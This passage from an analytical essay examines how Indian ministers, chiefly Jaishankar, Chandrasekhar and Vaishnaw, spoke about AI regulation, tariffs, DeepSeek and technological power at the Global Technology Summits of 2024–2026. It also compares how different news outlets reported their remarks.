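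The first version of the advisory was close to what Chandrasekhar had said at Bletchley Park about not letting innovation run ahead. It was also the kind of rule Sellitto had warned of, since a ministry that can withhold permission can keep a model out of the country. The second version was much closer to the hybrid Chandrasekhar had described in New Delhi. Nachiappan (2024), in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of agility. That is fair about the fortnight after 1 March, but he also reports that the ministry had never made clear whom the advisory covered or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Chandrasekhar had worried publicly in December about governments overreacting, so he might have been expected to settle both points first.

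## 2025 and 2026: tariffs, rival powers and the spread of AI

Chandrasekhar lost his race for a seat in Parliament in June 2024 and left the government. At the ninth summit, in April 2025, the IT ministry sent only civil servants. By then Donald Trump had returned to the US presidency, taking office in January. On 9 April, two days before the summit's public sessions began, he paused most of his new tariffs for ninety days while raising those on China. The organisers called one panel "'Tariffied' World: T minus 90".

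### Three powers in April 2025

Jaishankar's address on 11 April was mostly about how the United States, China and Europe had changed. According to Lokmat Times' *US has fundamentally changed its approach to engaging the world* (2025), an ANI report, he said the American change would have especially profound consequences for technology. The United States is the largest economy and the main source of new technology, and he also thought technology had become part of Trump's political project. "Tech has a big role in making America great again," he said, adding that this had been less clear in Trump's first term. In 2020 he had cited Biden's plan to invest at home first as a precedent for India's own policy, but now India had to plan around a harsher version of the same idea.

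StratNews Global's *Two Ts, One Planet* (2025) reported that he traced the change to speeches in Munich and at the AI Action Summit in Paris, and attributed them to "Vice President Harris". Her successor, JD Vance, gave the speeches, and warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. About 60 countries, including India and China, signed the Paris summit's closing statement, but the United States did not.

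Jaishankar described China's advance as "more of an unfolding rather than dramatic events". StratNews Global's report gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models had performed about as well as leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. It is unclear whether the minister or the reporter chose the example.

He said Europe had "probably" been in the best geopolitical position of all five years earlier, because it had good arrangements with the United States, Russia and China. But "today," he said, "every side of that triangle is under stress." This is an uncomfortable example for India, which also tries to stay on workable terms with all three. StratNews Global reported him as saying that "hedging on everybody" no longer works, although in 2021 he had expected countries to do that. Carnegie India's summary of the conversation that followed is milder, saying he recommended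 "judicious" technology partnerships because decisions about technology bind a country for a long time.

### The Goldilocks problem

His most widely reprinted remark was about relations between the United States and China. The Tribune's *Jaishankar highlights interplay between trade and tech at 9th Global Tech Summit*, also from ANI, begins the quotation halfway through, where he says that "even worse" would be deep collaboration between the two, with India "at the wrong end of it". The missing first half was presumably about severe conflict. He called this a Goldilocks problem because India would like something in between, which he did not expect to happen.

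ANI introduced the quotation as a remark about further collaboration, which leaves out half the problem. A severe conflict between Washington and Beijing would break supply chains and push other countries to take sides. But if they reached a comprehensive deal, they could settle technology and trade questions without India, and the United States would have less reason to court India. India benefits from some rivalry between them, though Jaishankar did not say so as bluntly in the published quotations.

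He also said that governments could once treat some sectors as ordinary commerce, but that the definition of what is sensitive had expanded and "nothing is only trade anymore." In 2022 he had left open whether his test for sharing data also applied to chips and telecom equipment. His later remark suggests that it does, but a test that covers everything is little help in deciding what to buy from whom. The phrase "trusted & transparent digital practices" comes from his post on X about the speech, which did not define it.

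He was more specific about trade and energy. An IANS story in the Morung Express, *India ready for urgent trade talks amid tough US stance*, quotes him promising "a very high degree of urgency" in the American talks because "we see a window". According to Carnegie India, he thought agreements with the United States, the EU and Britain offered more growth than those with countries to India's east. Business Today's *S. Jaishankar* (2025) reported that he linked AI to the revived interest in nuclear power. He accepted that India had to amend its nuclear liability law to reassure foreign suppliers, a rare case of an Indian minister naming a change India itself had to make to become a better partner. Parliament replaced the law that December.

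In 2020, Jaishankar had used the United States as his example of trust that had grown. But in August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil, and it reduced them only after a deal in February 2026.

Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, was more direct about China when he spoke later on 11 April. According to Carnegie India's summary, he said that Chinese investment would remain limited while India gave priority to trusted, reciprocal partnerships with developed economies. He also complained that Europe was putting climate rules and other non-trade matters into trade deals.

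### DeepSeek and the cybersecurity panel

A questioner asked Jaishankar whether India might ban DeepSeek as it had banned TikTok. "I will be deeply evasive about the answer," he said, according to The Tribune's *I don't think there is any determination*. He added that he did not think there was "any determination" at that time.

The finance ministry had already warned against using such tools on official devices because of the risk to confidential data. On 5 February, according to ANI, Vaishnaw had said that the government would host an open-source model like DeepSeek on Indian servers. The Delhi High Court had refused to speed up a petition to block DeepSeek, saying that people who thought it harmful need not use it.

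These positions conflict less than they appear to. DeepSeek's own app sends what users type to the company's servers in China, the problem Jaishankar raised in 2022 when he spoke of "trusted geographies". But DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and an Indian operator can run one without sending any data abroad. A ban on the app would therefore not have to cover the models. A model run in India could still give slanted answers or write insecure code. At the same summit Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official, recommended trusted vendors and suggested Meta's Llama as an alternative.

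The Indian official who spoke most directly about guardrails in 2025 was M. U. Nair, the national cybersecurity coordinator, who is not a minister. On a panel about AI and cybersecurity, he said that cyber threats cross borders and that countries needed to "sit together, form guardrails". ANI reported this under the headline *Global experts call for AI safety, regulation, and international cooperation* (2025), but the quotation is about protecting "the entire landscape" from cyber threats and does not mention rules for AI models. According to Carnegie India's summary, the panel recommended principles that apply to any technology and advised against norms written specifically for AI.

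ANI's story also quotes the Dutch cyber ambassador, Ernst Noorman, as saying that "twenty countries" had supported a UN resolution on safe AI. Carnegie India gives the number as 120, so the agency probably missed the word "hundred".

### One agency, many outlets

The Tribune ran ANI's story with the Goldilocks remark and marked it as unedited. Asianet Newsable ran it with a new introduction and most of the same quotations. Punjab Kesari and Times of Oman's *Jaishankar highlights interplay between trade and tech at 9th Global Tech Summit* (2025) also used it. None of these versions adds evidence about what Jaishankar said.

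ANI was also an official partner of the summit, along with Asianet and ThePrint. According to Carnegie India, the summit's videos had about 2.7 million views, 1.55 million of them through ANI, but the same report elsewhere gives only 592,043 views for all three partners together. A partner has good access and a reason to publicise the event, and its reporters are less likely to dwell on what a minister avoided. ANI did, however, run a separate story on the DeepSeek answer.

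StratNews Global did its own reporting and covered more of the speech, including his remark that the movement of skilled people now mattered much more in foreign policy. It also quoted his joke about India's digital public infrastructure, "We are giving away the source code, not the surveillance". The joke is not in the agency reports or Carnegie India's summary, and the article gets the American vice president wrong, so confirming the quote would require a recording.

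One of its quotations fits his earlier scepticism about calling data the new oil. If it is, he asked, who are the consumers, and "Where are the refineries?" Vaishnaw answered six months later, on 18 October 2025, at an NDTV conference in New Delhi. Lokmat Times' *Data is the new oil, data centres new refineries* (2025) reports him saying that India aims to become self-sufficient in digital infrastructure and critical minerals.

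### Vaishnaw's position and India's AI rules

Vaishnaw also spoke about AI regulation outside Carnegie India's summit. At a press conference in New Delhi in January 2025, he announced an AI Safety Institute with a hub and a network of partner institutions, each of which would work on particular problems. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he argued for a "techno-legal" approach that combines law and engineering. A law against deepfakes, for instance, is hard to enforce unless a court can reliably tell that a video is fake. He has also said that India made a conscious choice to lean towards innovation where it conflicts with regulation.

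The IT ministry made the same choice in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which included "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. The guidelines proposed no separate AI law and relied on existing laws and voluntary measures by companies. The ministry was stricter about online content. In February 2026 it required platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and gave them three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an official order.

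So the ministry kept to the division Chandrasekhar had drawn in 2023 and was strict about platforms but lenient about models. This approach suits harms that spread through posts and videos, and it avoids another permission rule like the one from March 2024. It does much less about a model that helps someone break into a computer network, because there may be no post to label or remove. A safety institute can find such an ability by testing, but under voluntary rules a company may release the model anyway.

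The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, had signalled this emphasis at the 2025 summit. Carnegie India reports that he described the international AI summits as moving from early worries about safety towards tangible benefits, and wanted India's own summit to deal with computing power, cost and talent. That meeting, the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, drew delegations from more than 80 countries, according to Rai's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). A Carnegie India review of the meeting by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) has a chapter titled "From Safety to Impact".

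Jaishankar also made his fullest remarks on AI governance in this period at another event. On 7 October 2025 he opened the Trust and Safety India Festival, a preparatory event for the AI summit. He called the promise and perils of technology "two sides of the same coin", according to the official text, Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *EAM's remarks at Trust & Safety India Festival 2025* (2025). Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape* (2025) reported that he wanted Indian-made tools and frameworks, and "self-assessment protocols". Self-assessment is closer to the guidelines' voluntary approach than to Chandrasekhar's promise to leave self-regulation behind.

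### "No Sputnik moment"

At the tenth summit, on 3 December 2026, Jaishankar said more about AI as a source of power than about how to govern it. The press reports quote him only briefly, so the order of the argument may be partly the reporters' own. Open Magazine's report is the most detailed.

He began with the technologies of the Cold War. Governments and a few institutions controlled the great advances in nuclear science, space and defence. A single event could show the world who was ahead, such as the explosion of the first atomic bomb near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in 1945, or the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Today, he said, "there's no Alamogordo moment, there's no Sputnik moment". Companies now sell the important technologies, people use them every day, and open-source developers spread them further.

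This helps weaker actors. He argued that a group with few resources can make up for some of its weakness by innovating, and gave the example of AI use by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and has attacked ships in the Red Sea. He also said that in the wars in Ukraine, the Gulf and the Red Sea, each new capability had quickly led to another that countered it. It is unclear from the reports what the Houthis use AI for. This matters because using it to guide a drone would be a very different threat from using it to translate propaganda.

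From this Jaishankar concluded that no country could shape the international order as tightly as before, and that the world was heading for an "unstable equilibrium". He called it unstable because technology is "so dynamic", and an equilibrium because he expected it to become "the default setting". He seems to have meant a long period in which the balance of power keeps shifting and nobody settles it. That is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in physics, where a slight push ends an unstable equilibrium.

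He said India should respond by identifying the technologies that add most to its national power, securing reliable supply chains and building trusted partnerships. He had already linked capability to diplomacy at a Hindustan Times conference on 14 November. Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026) quotes him as calling policies such as Atmanirbhar Bharat "the building blocks of a foreign policy".

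The claim that AI is widely available is truer of using it than of building it. Anyone can download an open model, but training the most advanced ones takes chips and data centres that few companies can afford. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had moved from the Carnegie Endowment to the AI company Anthropic, told a panel the same day that democratic countries needed to be at the frontier of AI, "even if that sometimes means export controls". Such controls would make little sense if the frontier were open to everyone. Anthropic sells closed models. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, favoured open ones: "Closed systems create dependencies; open systems create capacity." Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) reported both remarks and listed company executives and policy experts on the panel, but no minister.

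The distinction also matters for Jaishankar's advice. India needs trusted partners because chips and the machines that make them are still scarce. If AI were equally available to all, those suppliers would matter less, and India would mainly need people who could use it well. Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on supply chains for chips and AI, is meant to bring such partners together. India joined in February 2026, two months after the United States launched the grouping without it.

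He cited the Quad as evidence of how much diplomacy had already changed. He said it had started a decade earlier with a quite different agenda, and that technology was now central to its work. In 2021 he had praised it for practical projects, especially vaccines.

### Four readings of the 2026 speech

Open Magazine made the loss of control its main theme and used the Houthis to show how small actors can challenge established powers. The news agency PTI presented the same example as a warning about technology in the wrong hands. Kumar (2026), a Hindi version of the PTI story in the newspaper Jagran, put misuse in both of its highlighted points. A reader worried about misuse would expect the government to control who gets the technology, but by Open Magazine's account, Jaishankar thought it was spreading too fast for such controls.

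Jagran's headline was instead about India's need to use its diversity and talent, as was that of Hindustan Times' *Indians must leverage diversity and talent to stay ahead* (2026), published at lunchtime on the day of the speech. The Hindustan Times summary closely matches the end of the PTI story, including the point that India is ready for the new situation, so the two probably share a source. By that evening, Hindustan Times had published a second article, whose headline mentioned capabilities and trusted partnerships.

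On 5 December, Hindustan Times' editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) advised India to become "a dependable supplier in areas of its strength" and to work with trusted nations that lead in advanced technology. Jaishankar had spoken of the supply chains India needs, and the editorial added that other countries should need India too, which would give them a reason to keep supplying it even when relations are bad. It also accepted more dependence than Jaishankar usually does, since the trusted nation with the clearest lead in AI is the United States, whose tariffs on India had reached 50% the year before.
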